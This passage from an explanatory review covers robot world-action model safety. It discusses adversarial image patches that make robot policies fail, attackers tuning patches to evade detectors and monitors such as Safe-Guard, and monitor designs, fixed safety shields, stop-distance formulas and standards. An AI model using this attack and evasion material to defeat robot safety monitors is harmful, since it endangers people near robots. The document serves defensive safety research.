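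So far, learning to predict has not visibly protected WAMs against altered images. It is unclear whether it has any effect, because these WAMs and VLAs also differ in their encoders, training data and architecture. A better experiment would attack two versions of one policy that differ only in whether they learned to predict video. Yuan and colleagues trained such a pair, Fast-WAM and its commands-only counterpart, but none of the WAM attack studies described here includes the commands-only model.

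### Tests on real robots

Li and colleagues chose not to test BadWAM on a real robot. The attack searches for commands that make the task fail, and they could not set limits in advance on possible consequences such as collisions, dropped objects and injuries to people nearby. They write that such a test would need a separate safety layer and strict limits on motion and force.

Wu and colleagues tested the patch on a real robot arm, an AgileX Piper controlled by a version of Fast-WAM. With the patch, the arm failed all ten trials on each of three tasks that it could otherwise complete at least some of the time. The team used software to add the patch to the head camera's digital image instead of placing a physical patch in view. The experiment therefore shows that the failures occur outside a simulator, but not whether an attacker could cause them without access to the camera feed.

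It is unclear whether Lu and colleagues tested their attacks on a physical robot. They report 50 trials per condition on an SO-101, a small robot arm, which had to put a banana in a bowl. Under attack, Fast-WAM's success rate fell from 92% to zero and DreamWAM's from 80% to 20%. But they write in their ethics statement that all experiments took place in simulation and that the attacks modified the model's input images. The paper does not resolve this contradiction, so the figures cannot count as evidence about a printed patch.

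A patch placed in the scene probably disrupts a robot less than one inserted directly into the digital image. The TAPDreamer and PASA-KV methods both reduced Fast-WAM's success to zero when the patch was inserted into the image. Liu, Lin and colleagues adapted both methods to a simulated tabletop, where average success was 41.5% with TAPDreamer patches and 36.0% with PASA-KV patches, compared with 62.3% with a random patch. When the team moved its own patches away from the target object, to other parts of the table, the five policies succeeded in 50% to 91% of trials. The team also reports that printed versions of its patches disrupted a real robot, but the main paper gives no success rates for that test.

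There is more physical evidence for VLAs. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) studied an attacker who sees only the beginning of a task and cannot change the patch afterwards. The patches significantly reduced success in simulation and on real robots. *Robustness as a Transferable Skill* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested printed patches on a PiPER arm controlled by a VLA, and average success with the patches was 20.3%.

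### Making the policies more resistant

Wu and colleagues built a defence for Fast-WAM that limits how strongly any one part of the image can influence the commands. It learns normal levels of influence from clean trials and dampens anything that exceeds them, without needing to know where a patch is. Applying it to five of the 30 video layers raised success under three PASA-KV patches from 1.3% to 87.5%, and success without a patch stayed at 93.5%. Applying it to all 30 layers damaged the policy itself, reducing success without a patch to 53.0%.

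The patches in this test were made before the defence existed. An attacker who knew about the defence could design a patch that stays within the normal levels, but the team did not test such a patch. Chen and colleagues' detector for corrupted predictions looked similarly strong until they tested it against an attacker who took it into account. The defence targets unusually strong influence from a small area, so it may not help against SteerTrace, which spreads its change over the whole image.

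Developers can also train a policy on altered images. This normally requires new attacks and new training for every task, so Zhang, Yang and colleagues tested whether resistance learned on some tasks carries over to others. They measured how such training changed a VLA's image encoder on one set of tasks, then added the same change to the encoders of policies for different tasks. On the PiPER arm, this raised the average success rate when attacked with printed patches from 20.3% to 45.8%.

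## WAtcher: checking each action by predicting its outcome

Most WAMs carry out every chunk they generate without checking it. Shan and colleagues added a safety monitor called Safe-Guard to their WAM, WAtcher. Before the robot moves, WAtcher's video model predicts what the proposed chunk would lead to (a candidate-conditioned prediction), and Safe-Guard uses that prediction to allow or block the chunk.

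### One decision from start to finish

Suppose the mug again stands near the edge of the table. WAtcher takes in three camera images, the robot's joint positions and the instruction. Its policy proposes a chunk of 16 commands, which takes about a second to carry out.

The video model then runs again with those 16 commands held fixed. It starts with noise in place of the future and removes the noise in two steps, producing one small picture per camera of the scene at the end of the chunk. If the gripper is going to catch the side of the mug, the pictures should show the mug nearer the edge, or gone.

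The second run depends on how the team trained the model. The video tokens can read the command tokens, and the two received independent amounts of noise in training, so the network learned to predict an unknown future from known commands. A small training loss on the video made the command tokens influence the predicted future. Without this loss, a prediction for a fixed chunk was no more useful than a nominal one.

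Safe-Guard itself is a separate network with 1.7 million parameters, less than 0.2% of the size of the WAM. It reads the current images, the predicted images, the joint positions and all 16 commands. It gives each command a risk score between 0 and 1, written r₁ to r₁₆, and gives the chunk as a whole another score, r_chunk. The risk of the chunk is the highest of these:

ρ = max(r₁, …, r₁₆, r_chunk).

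A single dangerous command is therefore enough to reject the chunk. The whole-chunk score is meant to catch hazards that don't show up in any single command, such as an object that slips a little further with each movement. Without it, Safe-Guard caught 91.7% of the hazards in a test of 300 cases, down from 94.3%.

If ρ is below a threshold, the robot carries out the chunk. Otherwise, without opening or closing its gripper, it moves back in at most 16 small steps towards the point where the last accepted chunk began. It then takes new images, and the policy proposes another chunk. After three rejections in a row, the robot stops.

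Proposing a chunk of actions takes 92 milliseconds and checking it takes another 32, almost all of them for the prediction. Safe-Guard does not check again until the chunk is finished, about a second later, by which time a reaching hand could have moved half a metre.

### How the team made 25,434 labelled examples

Ordinary demonstrations contain few accidents, so Shan and colleagues wrote software to produce accidents. The software returns the simulator to a moment in a successful demonstration, alters the next chunk of actions and runs the altered version. It might aim the gripper slightly below the table top, open the gripper too early, or loosen its grip while it carries something. Xu and colleagues altered demonstrations in a similar way to teach Cosmos Policy about failure.

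The label depends on what the simulator records when the chunk runs, so an altered chunk that does no harm counts as safe. Failing the task does not by itself count as a hazard.

| Hazard | What the simulator has to record | Hazardous examples |
|---|---|---|
| Unintended contact | The robot or a held object touches something outside an intended grasp, with an impulse above 0.005 newton-seconds in one simulation step | 3,282 |
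| Loss of support | An object drops more than 3 cm within half a second of leaving the gripper, outside a planned release | 3,270 |
| General motion error | A shifted, hurried, delayed or outdated command causes one of these events, or takes a joint to its limit | 714 |
| Danger to a person or animal | A knife touches a hand, or a sharp object comes within 5 cm of a model animal | 126 |

Together these make 7,392 hazardous examples out of 25,434. All but 258 of the examples come from simulators.

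Every chunk has to be run because the same commands can be harmless in one scene and cause a collision in another. In a separate test, the team ran two fixed command sequences in many layouts and recorded a contact in 79 of 160 runs.

The rules left 6.8% of the examples ambiguous, mostly light touches and slow slips. A language model reviewed the recordings of these examples, and the team discarded any that the model could not resolve. Two people labelled 300 random examples by watching video, and their labels matched the automatic ones on 95.7% of them.

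The contact rule is strict, with a threshold equivalent to an average force of 1.25 newtons over a 4-millisecond simulation step, roughly the weight of a small apple. Many of the recorded hazards are therefore light bumps that would harm nobody. Fewer than 2% of the hazardous examples involve a person or an animal, so Safe-Guard has mostly learned about objects being knocked or dropped.

### ContactGuard and SAFE

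Two earlier monitors took different approaches. *ContactGuard* (Zheng, Johnson-Roberson and Zhi, 2026) uses a small world model trained separately from the policy. The monitor runs only when a chunk is about to close the gripper. Half a second before the closure, it predicts a compressed description of the scene half a second after the closure, and a simple formula turns that description into a probability that the grasp will fail. If the probability is too high, the robot aborts before it touches anything. The whole check takes 22 milliseconds and needs no access to the policy's internals.

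ContactGuard was tested on a real two-armed robot, with 50 grasps each of a cup, a box, a pencil and a towel. It caught 88% of failed cup grasps and wrongly aborted 8% of good ones. For the box, it caught every failure but wrongly aborted 25% of good grasps. It cannot recover after an abort, so something else has to finish the task.

*SAFE* (2025) describes a monitor that estimates how likely a task is to fail from a VLA's internal features, without predicting the scene. In several VLAs, these features moved into the same region during failures whatever the task, so one small network can monitor many tasks. In simulation, its AUC averaged 0.78 on tasks it had not trained on, and it added less than a millisecond per decision.

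SAFE learns from whole trials labelled as success or failure, so it estimates the risk that the task will fail, not the risk of physical danger. In two of the real-robot examples, the alarm came after the policy had frozen or the object had slipped out of the gripper.

### Detection on familiar and unfamiliar tasks

Shan and colleagues ran the main detection test on 1,352 new examples from scenes that no detector had seen. They tested their own versions of the better-known monitors, trained on their hazard data, so those monitors' scores do not describe the original systems. The table gives balanced accuracy in percent, where guessing scores 50.

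| Monitor | New scenes | Unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric collision check | 72.2 | – |
| SAFE-style | 81.8 | 66.4 |
| ContactGuard-style | 87.9 | 70.8 |
| Fine-tuned vision-language model, 8 billion parameters | 89.4 | 73.7 |
| Safe-Guard | 92.1 | 75.9 |

In the training run that the team selected, Safe-Guard caught 567 of 613 hazards and wrongly rejected 60 of 739 safe chunks. On four tasks that the policy had practised but that were missing from Safe-Guard's training data, the monitor lost more than a third of its advantage over guessing.

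New kinds of hazard were also a problem. When trained without one kind of hazard, an earlier version of Safe-Guard caught 61.3% of that kind on average. It recognised unfamiliar collisions better than unfamiliar drops.

The team tested ten general-purpose AI models on 300 cases, without examples or predicted images. The best scored 73.0%, compared with 94.2% for Safe-Guard. In one group of cases, the robot made the same cut with a knife each time, but the position of the person's hand varied. Seven of the ten models raised an alarm in nearly all the safe versions as well, so they were reacting to the knife and not to the position of the hand.

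GPT-6-Astra's score rose to 81.0% when it was given predicted images, a drawing of the gripper's path, the rules and some examples. It then scored 74.4% on a sample from the unseen tasks, close to the 77.0% of the earlier Safe-Guard. Safe-Guard's lead is therefore largest in situations its training data covers. It is also far faster than the general models, which typically took 21 to 48 seconds to answer.

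### Why the prediction has to match the commands

Shan and colleagues retrained Safe-Guard with different pictures of the future and compared the results on 2,912 examples. Every version also received the current images, the joint positions and the commands.

| Picture of the future | Balanced accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 84.9 |
| Nominal prediction | 86.0 |
| Drawing of the arm in its final position, without physics | 86.5 |
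| Candidate-conditioned prediction by a separate world model | 87.6 |
| Candidate-conditioned prediction by WAtcher's video model | 89.7 |
| Candidate-conditioned prediction by the larger model it learned from | 91.4 |
| The simulator's actual outcome | 93.6 |

Adding candidate-conditioned predictions to the current images improved Safe-Guard's performance by 4.8 points, while adding nominal predictions improved it by only 1.1. Most of the examples contain altered commands, but the nominal picture shows the predicted result of the policy's own commands. If one chunk lifts the mug and another pushes it off the table, both come with the same nominal picture, which can't help distinguish them. On average, nominal pictures resembled the real outcome less than the current image did.

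Nominal prediction did no better on chunks that the policy itself had proposed, which are the ones a working robot needs to check. It added 0.9 points on these chunks, while candidate-conditioned prediction added 5.1. The WAM may form the nominal prediction while the commands are still partly noise, or the prediction may tend to show success because the policy learned from successful demonstrations. Safe-Guard may also have learned to give it little weight after training on so many examples where it was wrong. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations, but it is evidence against using the WAM's nominal prediction as a safety check.

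Candidate-conditioned prediction helped most with drops, raising balanced accuracy for losses of support from 79.6% to 87.5%, compared with a rise from 88.4% to 91.0% for contacts. A monitor can infer many collisions from the list of commands, which shows roughly where the arm will go. Whether a mug stays in the gripper also depends on how it is held and balanced. When the team painted over the arm in the predicted pictures, three quarters of the overall gain remained, so Safe-Guard was using more than the arm's position.

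The predicted pictures are crude. By a standard measure of visual similarity, they were only slightly closer to the real outcome than a copy of the current image was. Safe-Guard relies on them less than on the commands. Swapping in the prediction from another example lowered its balanced accuracy on the 300 cases by 10.9 points, while swapping the commands lowered it by 36.8 points.

ContactGuard provides separate evidence from a real robot. With the same encoder and the same kind of classifier, using the predicted scene instead of the current one raised the AUC from 0.83 to 0.96 for the cup and from 0.86 to 0.90 for the towel. Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026) explain in *ReAP* that a scene can look normal even though the next chunk of actions will ruin it, so the current view is not enough. Their monitor combines a detector for the current image with a predictor for the proposed chunk, and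 raises an alarm if either indicates high risk. It beat the other monitors they tested on a combined measure of accuracy and early warning, including in tests with Fast-WAM.

### Hazards while the robot is working

A detector that scores well on recorded examples may still be of little use on a moving robot, because each rejection changes what happens next. Shan and colleagues therefore tested WAtcher in 400 simulated trials on four tasks from Safe-Guard's training data, set in new scenes, and in another 400 on the four unseen tasks. They adjusted the other monitors to reject about the same share of chunks as WAtcher. The table shows the percentage of trials with at least one hazard.

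| Monitor | Training tasks | Unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0 | 29.8 |
| Safe-Guard without a prediction | 16.8 | 21.8 |
| ContactGuard-style | 15.3 | 21.0 |
| Safe-Guard with nominal prediction | 14.8 | – |
| Safe-Guard | 10.8 | 17.3 |

Safe-Guard reduced hazardous trials by 60% on the training tasks and 42% on the unseen ones. Task success did not fall, and on the training tasks it rose slightly, from 78.5% to 81.3%.

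A robot that retreats often has fewer accidents, even if it retreats at the wrong moments. To measure this effect, the team rejected chunks at random in a smaller test of 80 trials in randomised scenes. Random rejection reduced hazardous trials only from 27.5% to 25.0%, while Safe-Guard reduced them to 10.0%, so most of the improvement came from rejecting the right chunks.

The trials counted hazards using almost the same rules that produced the training labels, and nobody checked the counts by eye. The results show that Safe-Guard prevents the events it was trained to prevent, including very light contacts, but not how many injuries or breakages it would prevent in a kitchen.

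The method also worked on a different WAM, the joint version of Fast-WAM. With a retrained Safe-Guard, hazardous trials fell from 25.8% to 11.3%. The standard version of Fast-WAM was unsuitable because its attention mask prevents the future-video tokens from attending to the commands, so it would predict the same future for every chunk.

### Collisions and drops

A robot can avoid some collisions without a learned prediction. Given the shapes of the arm and the objects around it, a program can calculate the space that a movement will sweep through. Shan and colleagues compared this kind of geometric check with an earlier version of Safe-Guard, over the same 400 trials and at nearly the same rejection rate. The table counts hazardous trials by the first hazard that occurred.

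| Check | Contact | Loss of support | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52 | 56 | 108 |
| Geometric check | 11 | 49 | 60 |
| Safe-Guard, earlier version | 14 | 25 | 39 |
| Both together | 9 | 27 | 36 |

The geometric check was slightly better at preventing contacts but prevented hardly any drops. It calculates where things are, and a mug about to slip can be in the same place as one held firmly. Adding it to Safe-Guard reduced the number of contact trials by five but hardly changed the total.

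This comparison favors the geometric check because the simulator gave it the exact shape and position of every object, which a real robot would have to estimate from its cameras. However, the check's rules do not come from training data, which is an advantage for limits that a robot must never cross. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) recommends enforcing such limits separately from the world model's predictions.

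With the earlier Safe-Guard, 39 trials were still hazardous. In 22 of them, the hazard began with a dangerous chunk that Safe-Guard had accepted. In another 12, mostly drops, an accepted chunk set up an accident that happened only after the chunk ended, such as an object tipping over once the robot let go. A prediction that covers about one second cannot show such an accident. Two hazards began during a retreat or a protective stop, and three remained unexplained.

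### What a 5.3% false-alarm rate means

The earlier Safe-Guard wrongly rejected 5.3% of safe chunks. At about one chunk a second, a robot that works without a break would have

60 × 0.053 ≈ 3.2

false alarms a minute, or one every 19 seconds. In simulation each cost a retreat of 1.4 seconds on average, so the robot would spend about four and a half seconds of every minute backing away from nothing. False alarms may come in clusters, because the policy often proposes a similar chunk after a retreat.

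Most of Safe-Guard's rejections were false alarms because hazardous chunks are rare. The policy proposed 9,936 chunks in the 400 trials, and only 178 were hazardous. Safe-Guard rejected 146 of those and 520 safe ones, so 78% of its rejections were mistakes.

In 160 trials, lowering the threshold from 0.60 to 0.30 reduced hazardous trials from 12.5% to 5.6%, but raised the share of rejected chunks from 3.1% to 9.8% and more than tripled the time spent retreating.

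Whether such a rate is acceptable depends on what the robot does after an alarm. Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, calculated this for robots that respond by stopping, resetting the scene and starting again. Let p be the share of trials that would fail, S the average cost saved per failed trial by stopping it early, and K the average extra cost of restarting a trial that would have succeeded. The monitor saves time overall only if it interrupts less than a fraction

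f = (p / (1 − p)) · (S / K)

of the successful trials. When failures are rare, p is small and so is f. For the two VLAs in the study, even a perfect detector that recognised every failure at once could afford to interrupt only 2.0% to 3.3% of successful trials.

That limit applies to whole trials, while Safe-Guard's 5.3% applies to single chunks. A simulated trial with WAtcher had about 24 chunks, so if false alarms were independent, about 73% of trials would contain at least one. A robot that started over at each alarm would waste far more time than it saved. Safe-Guard's false alarms are tolerable only because the robot retreats briefly and then continues the task. The calculation in *RESCUE* also leaves out injuries, and preventing them could justify many more interruptions when people are nearby.

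A retreat does not always help. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues returned simulated robots to earlier moments of failed trials and tried different responses. In one setting, 14 of 66 failed trials contained a moment from which the policy had a good chance of succeeding if it carried on. The number rose to 34 when the robot could also make a scripted retreat. In other settings, the same retreat made success less likely.

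### Staged hazards on a real arm

Shan and colleagues also tested Safe-Guard on a real UR7e arm, with three hazards in 20 layouts each. The hazards were a bottle in the arm's path, a cup near the edge of the table, and commands lowered so that the gripper would press into the table. Two observers judged the results without knowing which monitor was running. The team ran another 60 layouts without a hazard to count false alarms.

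| Check | Hazards in 60 runs | False alarms in 60 safe layouts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43 | – |
| Collision check with a depth camera | 19 | 9 |
| Safe-Guard without a prediction | 13 | 4 |
| ContactGuard-style | 11 | 5 |
| Safe-Guard | 6 | 3 |

The robot also finished its task more often, in 44 of the 60 hazard runs compared with 18 without a check. In 200 trials without staged hazards, it succeeded in 74.0% with Safe-Guard on and 75.5% with it off, a difference of three trials.

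Safe-Guard first needed further training for this arm, using 258 real examples that a person had verified. The version trained only in simulation left 25 hazards, and a version trained only on the real examples left 23. The real examples used a mug and a box, so the test bottle and cup were new to Safe-Guard, but the lowered commands were the same kind of alteration that had produced its training data.

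The real-world predictions were poor. In the team's sample pictures, which are nominal predictions, detail was lost after about 0.3 seconds, but Safe-Guard uses a picture of the scene 1.07 seconds ahead. That far ahead, the picture shows at most a rough layout. It still seems to have helped, since hazards fell from 13 to 6 when Safe-Guard was given the picture. None of the three scenarios involved a person, and the bottle and the cup did not move until the robot touched them.

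### Altered images and shared mistakes

Shan and colleagues did not test WAtcher on images that an attacker had altered. They varied the brightness and colour of Safe-Guard's training images by up to 25%. This prepares Safe-Guard for different lighting but not for a pattern designed to mislead it.

Safe-Guard might catch some attacks. It receives the commands and joint positions directly rather than through a camera, so it could detect a chunk that would swing the arm into its joint limits. But it needs images to locate the mug, and it shares its cameras with the policy, so one altered image could mislead both. An attacker who knew about Safe-Guard could also design the attack to get a low risk score, much as Chen and colleagues' attacker learned to avoid their detector. The obvious experiment is to run an attack such as SteerTrace on WAtcher with and without Safe-Guard, then let the attacker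 take Safe-Guard into account.

In their survey of world-model safety, Wang and colleagues recommend testing monitors with faulty sensors, late alarms and unavailable backup controllers. Shan and colleagues report on missed hazards, false alarms and hazards during retreats, but not on the breakdowns that Wang and colleagues list.

If the policy and Safe-Guard share a video model, they can fail together even without an attacker. If the model cannot predict a certain kind of accident, the policy may propose a chunk that causes it and Safe-Guard may accept the chunk. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, warns that a shared fault in sensing, modelling or timing can disable several safeguards at once. A separate world model would be less likely to make the same mistakes as the policy. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) describes a monitor of this kind, Check-VLA, whose world model stays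 fixed while it checks each chunk. In WAtcher's comparison, the separate model was about two points less accurate than the shared one on average, but we can't tell from that average which accidents each model missed.

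## Safety limits enforced outside the learned model

Safe-Guard and the policy it checks can make the same mistake because both depend on learned predictions. Engineers can reduce this risk by enforcing the most important limits with fixed rules, such as a ban on moving the arm into a space where sensors detect an obstacle. A wrong prediction cannot change such a rule, although a faulty sensor can still make it fail.

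*Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (Zhong, Liu and Wang, 2026) combines a learned predictor with a set of fixed rules, called a shield. The predictor estimates which movement is likely to work best, and the shield determines which movements the robot may make.

### Predicting without pictures

Each decision starts with a set of candidate action chunks, which can come from a VLA policy, a conventional motion planner or a library of ready-made movements such as grasping and retreating. The tested system compared 16 chunks at a time and predicted the result of each over the next two seconds.

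Its forward model is a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which predicts a compressed description of the future and never turns it into pictures. The predictor F takes the encoded camera images z, a chunk a and a description e of the robot, and outputs

ẑ = F(z, a, e).

During training, another encoder converts the recorded future images into a target z*, and the error is ‖ẑ − z*‖², summed over several future moments.

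Most WAMs also predict compressed data, but that data has to contain enough detail to rebuild the video. A JEPA can leave out the pattern on the wallpaper and use its capacity to represent the position of the mug. It also needs less computation. Zhong and colleagues cite an earlier JEPA that took 16 seconds to plan one action, while a comparable system with a video generator took about four minutes. But a person cannot view a JEPA's predictions, because the model has no decoder to turn them into images.

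Small networks then use each prediction to estimate the chunk's progress on the task and the probabilities of a collision, of getting stuck and of failure. The software combines these into a cost,

J = −λ₁ · progress + λ₂ · p_collision + λ₃ · p_stuck + λ₄ · p_failure + λ₅ · u + λ₆ · c,

where u is the model's uncertainty, c penalises jerky or strenuous movement, and the λs are fixed weights. A lower cost is better.

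### Choosing only among permitted actions

The shield contains no learned parameters. It applies eight yes-or-no tests to each chunk, using the robot's exact dimensions and a map of the occupied space around it. The tests cover:

- collisions with obstacles
- collisions between parts of the robot
- joint limits
- speed and acceleration
- balance
- slopes and steps
- forbidden areas
- whether the robot could still brake safely afterwards

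A chunk has to pass all eight. If P is the set of chunks that pass, the robot starts to carry out

a* = the chunk in P with the lowest J,

and then decides again.

The robot can use learned predictions only to choose among the action chunks that the shield permits. Suppose the model predicts with complete confidence that a quick swing across the table is harmless, but the map shows someone's arm in the way. The shield removes the swing regardless of its score. If two slower movements remain, the robot can still use the predictions to pick the one less likely to spill the mug.

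A very large penalty for predicted collisions would not give the same protection. If the model wrongly assigns a collision zero probability, the penalty λ₂ · p_collision is zero, however large λ₂ is.

If no chunk passes, the robot brakes. If that does not resolve the problem, it backs up along its recent path, looks for more options, and finally asks a human operator to take over.

### Risk scores that mean what they say

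A risk score is calibrated if it matches how often the event happens. For example, about 20% of the action chunks with a predicted collision risk of 20% should lead to a collision. A model can rank chunks perfectly without being calibrated. If it gave every dangerous chunk a risk of 90% and every safe one 60%, the ranking would be correct, but a monitor with a 50% cutoff would reject every chunk and keep the robot stopped.

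To measure calibration, Zhong and colleagues sort the predictions by size into 15 equal groups and calculate

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) · |actual_b − predicted_b|.

Here n_b is the number of predictions in group b, n is the total, "actual" is the share that collided and "predicted" is the average predicted risk. A perfectly calibrated model scores 0. The team added a calibration term to the training error and then rescaled the scores using separate data. Without the added term, the AUC was almost the same (0.87 instead of 0.88), but the calibration error rose from 0.04 to 0.14.

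Scores calibrated for one building can be wrong in another with different lighting. They can also be too low for the chunk the robot chooses, because of the optimizer's curse.

The team's main safety measure is the share of collisions missed, which it reports as 14% for its predictor and 21% for a version built on an earlier JEPA's features. These figures are hard to interpret because the team says it set every method's threshold to catch 90% of collisions. Every method should therefore miss about 10%, yet random guessing missed 88%. The team explains that it chose the thresholds on one set of data and measured the misses on another, which could account for a difference of a few percentage points but hardly for a miss rate of 88%.

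### Results in simulation

Zhong and colleagues tested the complete system on LIBERO-Long, with 600 simulated trials per set-up and no real robot. The tasks involve only one kind of arm, so the experiments do not test whether one predictor can serve different robots, as the paper's title suggests. The table gives the percentage of trials with each outcome.

| Set-up | Success | Collision | Stuck | Human help needed |
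|---|---|---|---|---|
| First proposal, unchecked | 54 | 18 | 12 | 21 |
| Simple geometric check | 53 | 11 | 14 | 17 |
| Shield only | 55 | 4 | 17 | 15 |
| Predictor only | 59 | 9 | 10 | 16 |
| Shield with random choice | 31 | 7 | 22 | 29 |
| Predictor and shield | 62 | 3 | 9 | 12 |
| Best choice in hindsight | 74 | 1 | 4 | 6 |

The shield alone reduced the collision rate from 18% to 4%. Adding the predictor lowered it only to 3%, a difference of about six trials in 600, which could be due to chance.

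The predictor mainly helped the robot finish its tasks. With the shield alone, the robot got stuck in 17% of trials, compared with 9% when it also had the predictor. Adding the predictor also raised the success rate by seven percentage points, which is unlikely to be chance (p ≈ 0.014). The combined system's success rate was three points higher than that of the predictor alone. The team acknowledges that this difference could be chance (p ≈ 0.29), but the combined system had only a third as many collisions.

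The robot still hit something in 3% of trials, even though the shield had approved every selected chunk. Some of these collisions may have happened while the robot was backing up. Others may have happened because the shield lacked information. The team says the shield can miss hazards such as a transparent obstacle, a load that lengthens the braking distance, or a person who moves into the robot's path after the check.

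On a small computer that a robot could carry, a full decision typically took 590 milliseconds, but the shield needed only 14 milliseconds. If the predictor's ranking arrives too late, the robot can continue with just the policy's proposals and the shield. The robot then performs less well, but the same limits apply.

### Stops that bypass the policy

Factory robots have long relied on a similar separation. A safety controller, independent of the program that plans the robot's movements, reads its own sensors and can slow or stop the motors. It can enforce a speed limit on the arm and a force limit that stops the arm when it presses too hard against something.

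Separation monitoring keeps the robot away from people. The International Organization for Standardization's *Safety of machinery* (2024), the current edition of ISO 13855, calls this speed and separation control. The machine slows down or changes its path depending on where its sensors detect a person's body.

A protective stop halts the robot automatically, for instance when someone crosses a light beam, steps on a pressure-sensitive mat or opens a gate. The signal goes from the sensor through the safety controller to the brakes and motors. It doesn't pass through the WAM, so the WAM cannot delay the stop even if it predicts that the person is about to step back.

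### How much distance a stop requires

A protective stop works only if it finishes before the person reaches the danger. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a guide from a maker of safety equipment, gives the formula in the 2024 edition:

S = K · T + D + Z.

S is the required distance between the sensor's detection zone and the hazard, and K is the person's approach speed. T is the total time from detection until the machine is safe. D (D_DS in the standard) is the distance a hand or other body part can get past the sensor before triggering it. Z covers other uncertainties, such as measurement errors and weakening brakes.

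For a person walking at 1.6 metres per second and a total stopping time of 0.5 seconds, the main term is

K · T = 1.6 × 0.5 = 0.8 m.

The sensor therefore has to detect the person at a distance of at least 0.8 metres plus D and Z from the hazard. For a reaching arm, the standard uses a speed of 2 metres per second, which would make the main term one metre. But the standard allows 1.6 metres per second when the calculated distance exceeds half a metre, so the main term is again 0.8 metres.

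If the robot itself is moving towards the person, the distance has to include its own travel:

S_M = v₀ · T − (d/2) · t_m² + (a/2) · t_s².

Here v₀ is the robot's starting speed, d its deceleration, t_m the braking time, a any acceleration before braking, and t_s the safety system's response time. Suppose the robot moves at 0.5 metres per second, holds that speed for the 0.1 seconds the safety system takes to respond, and then brakes evenly to a stop in 0.4 seconds. Its deceleration is 1.25 metres per second squared, and S_M is 0.25 − 0.10 = 0.15 metres. The required distance rises to 0.95 metres plus D and Z.

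The formula also shows why a stop should not wait for a large model, since T has to include every delay between detection and safety. The typical 590-millisecond decision of Zhong and colleagues' system would add 0.94 metres, while the shield's 14 milliseconds would add about 0.02 metres. Safety engineers also have to plan for slow responses. One in a hundred of the system's decisions took longer than 870 milliseconds, and a delay of that length would add about 1.4 metres.

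These distances assume that people walk or reach towards a machine. The standard does not cover people running, jumping or falling towards it, and it does not cover children under 14, so it would not apply to a toddler running into the kitchen.

### Hot coffee, falling mugs and knives

A robot can injure someone without exceeding a speed or force limit. It could carry a mug of hot coffee slowly, then tip it over someone's lap. Separation monitoring would help if it kept everyone well away, but a robot that hands people coffee has to come close. The distances in ISO 13855 are not meant to protect people from falling objects or from ejected solids or liquids.

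A protective stop cannot keep a mug from falling once the gripper has released it, and it can cause a drop if the gripper needs power to hold on. Learned prediction can help here, since Safe-Guard prevented many more drops than a geometric collision check did.

With a knife, the force limit can be the wrong measure. Suppose the robot presses with 10 newtons, about the weight of a litre of water. Spread over one square centimetre of a blunt gripper, that is a pressure of

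10 N / 0.0001 m² = 100,000 Pa.

A force that is harmless from a padded arm can push a blade through skin, however slowly the arm moves. Ten newtons spread over one square centimetre produces a pressure of 100,000 pascals. Along one centimetre of a blade edge 0.01 millimetres thick, the same force produces 100 million pascals, a thousand times as much.

A fixed rule could forbid a robot from bringing a knife within 30 centimetres of a hand. But to apply the rule, the robot has to recognise the knife and the hand, normally with a learned vision model, and an error in recognition could make the rule useless.

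### Standards for factories, homes and humanoids

Technical standards are usually voluntary, but they help a manufacturer show that a product meets the law. ISO published a new edition of ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots, in 2025. Part 1 covers robots for industrial environments and excludes medical robots, consumer products and service robots used where the public has access (ISO, 2025). Part 2 covers how companies build robots into complete applications and work cells (ISO, 2025). The standard therefore covers a WAM-controlled arm in a factory but not the same arm in someone's kitchen.

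The changes listed in ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025 Robots and Robotic Devices Safety* include clearer requirements for safety controls, two robot classes, a maximum-force test for one class, and cybersecurity. The new edition also incorporates the earlier rules for robots that work alongside people, according to Control Design's *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit*. Neither the published scopes nor these summaries mention learned prediction.

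ISO 13482 covers service robots, including those for personal use. A new edition is due to replace the 2014 one, and in mid-2026 ISO listed it as a final draft in the approval phase. It was still unpublished in September, according to Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026), a summary of a guide for manufacturers and buyers.

These standards do not fully cover humanoids. BSI, the British standards body, notes that ISO 10218 does not address the risks of a robot that moves around, and that ISO 13482 does not address industrial settings. A proposed standard, ISO 25785-1, would cover industrial robots that have to balance actively, including two-legged ones. ISO listed it as a committee draft in mid-2026. Work began in July 2025 on a three-year timetable, according to *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* by Novanta, a company in the working group. That would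 put publication around mid-2028. The draft's scope does not mention learned prediction either, and it excludes household robots.

Cutting power to the motors usually makes an arm bolted to a table safer, but it may make a two-legged robot fall on someone. A two-legged robot needs a way to stop moving while its motors keep it upright.

China has moved faster on humanoids. Its market regulator approved six national standards in 2026, including one on how humanoids perceive their surroundings, according to Gasgoo's *Daimon Robotics Participates in Drafting 6 National Standards for Humanoid Robots* (2026). Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) describes a draft government plan for at least 100 key standards by 2028, on topics including safety governance and testing.

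### European law from January 2027

The European Union's Machinery Directive, 2006/42/EC, applies until 20 January 2027, when the Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, replaces it. Dealers may continue to sell machines that manufacturers placed on the market under the directive before that date.

Several of the regulation's general requirements are relevant to the failures of WAMs, although it sets none specifically for learned prediction, such as how often a predicted future must match what happens. Nothing that a machine is holding may fall or fly out, and nothing may prevent the machine from stopping after a stop command. Where the risks warrant it, control systems must also withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties". Now that researchers have published attacks such as SteerTrace, a manufacturer may find it hard to argue that altered camera images are unforeseeable.

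Under other requirements, machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that operate with some autonomy may not act beyond their defined task and movement space. A shield can enforce the movement space, but the task is harder to enforce because policies such as Fast-WAM sometimes complete tasks that nobody requested. Where relevant, the machines must also communicate their planned actions to operators in a way they can understand. A WAM's predicted video might serve this purpose, but only if the commands lead to the future it shows.

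It is unclear whether these provisions cover a typical WAM. The regulation's annex on safety requirements does not define "self-evolving", and a manufacturer could argue that a network whose weights stay fixed after training does not evolve.

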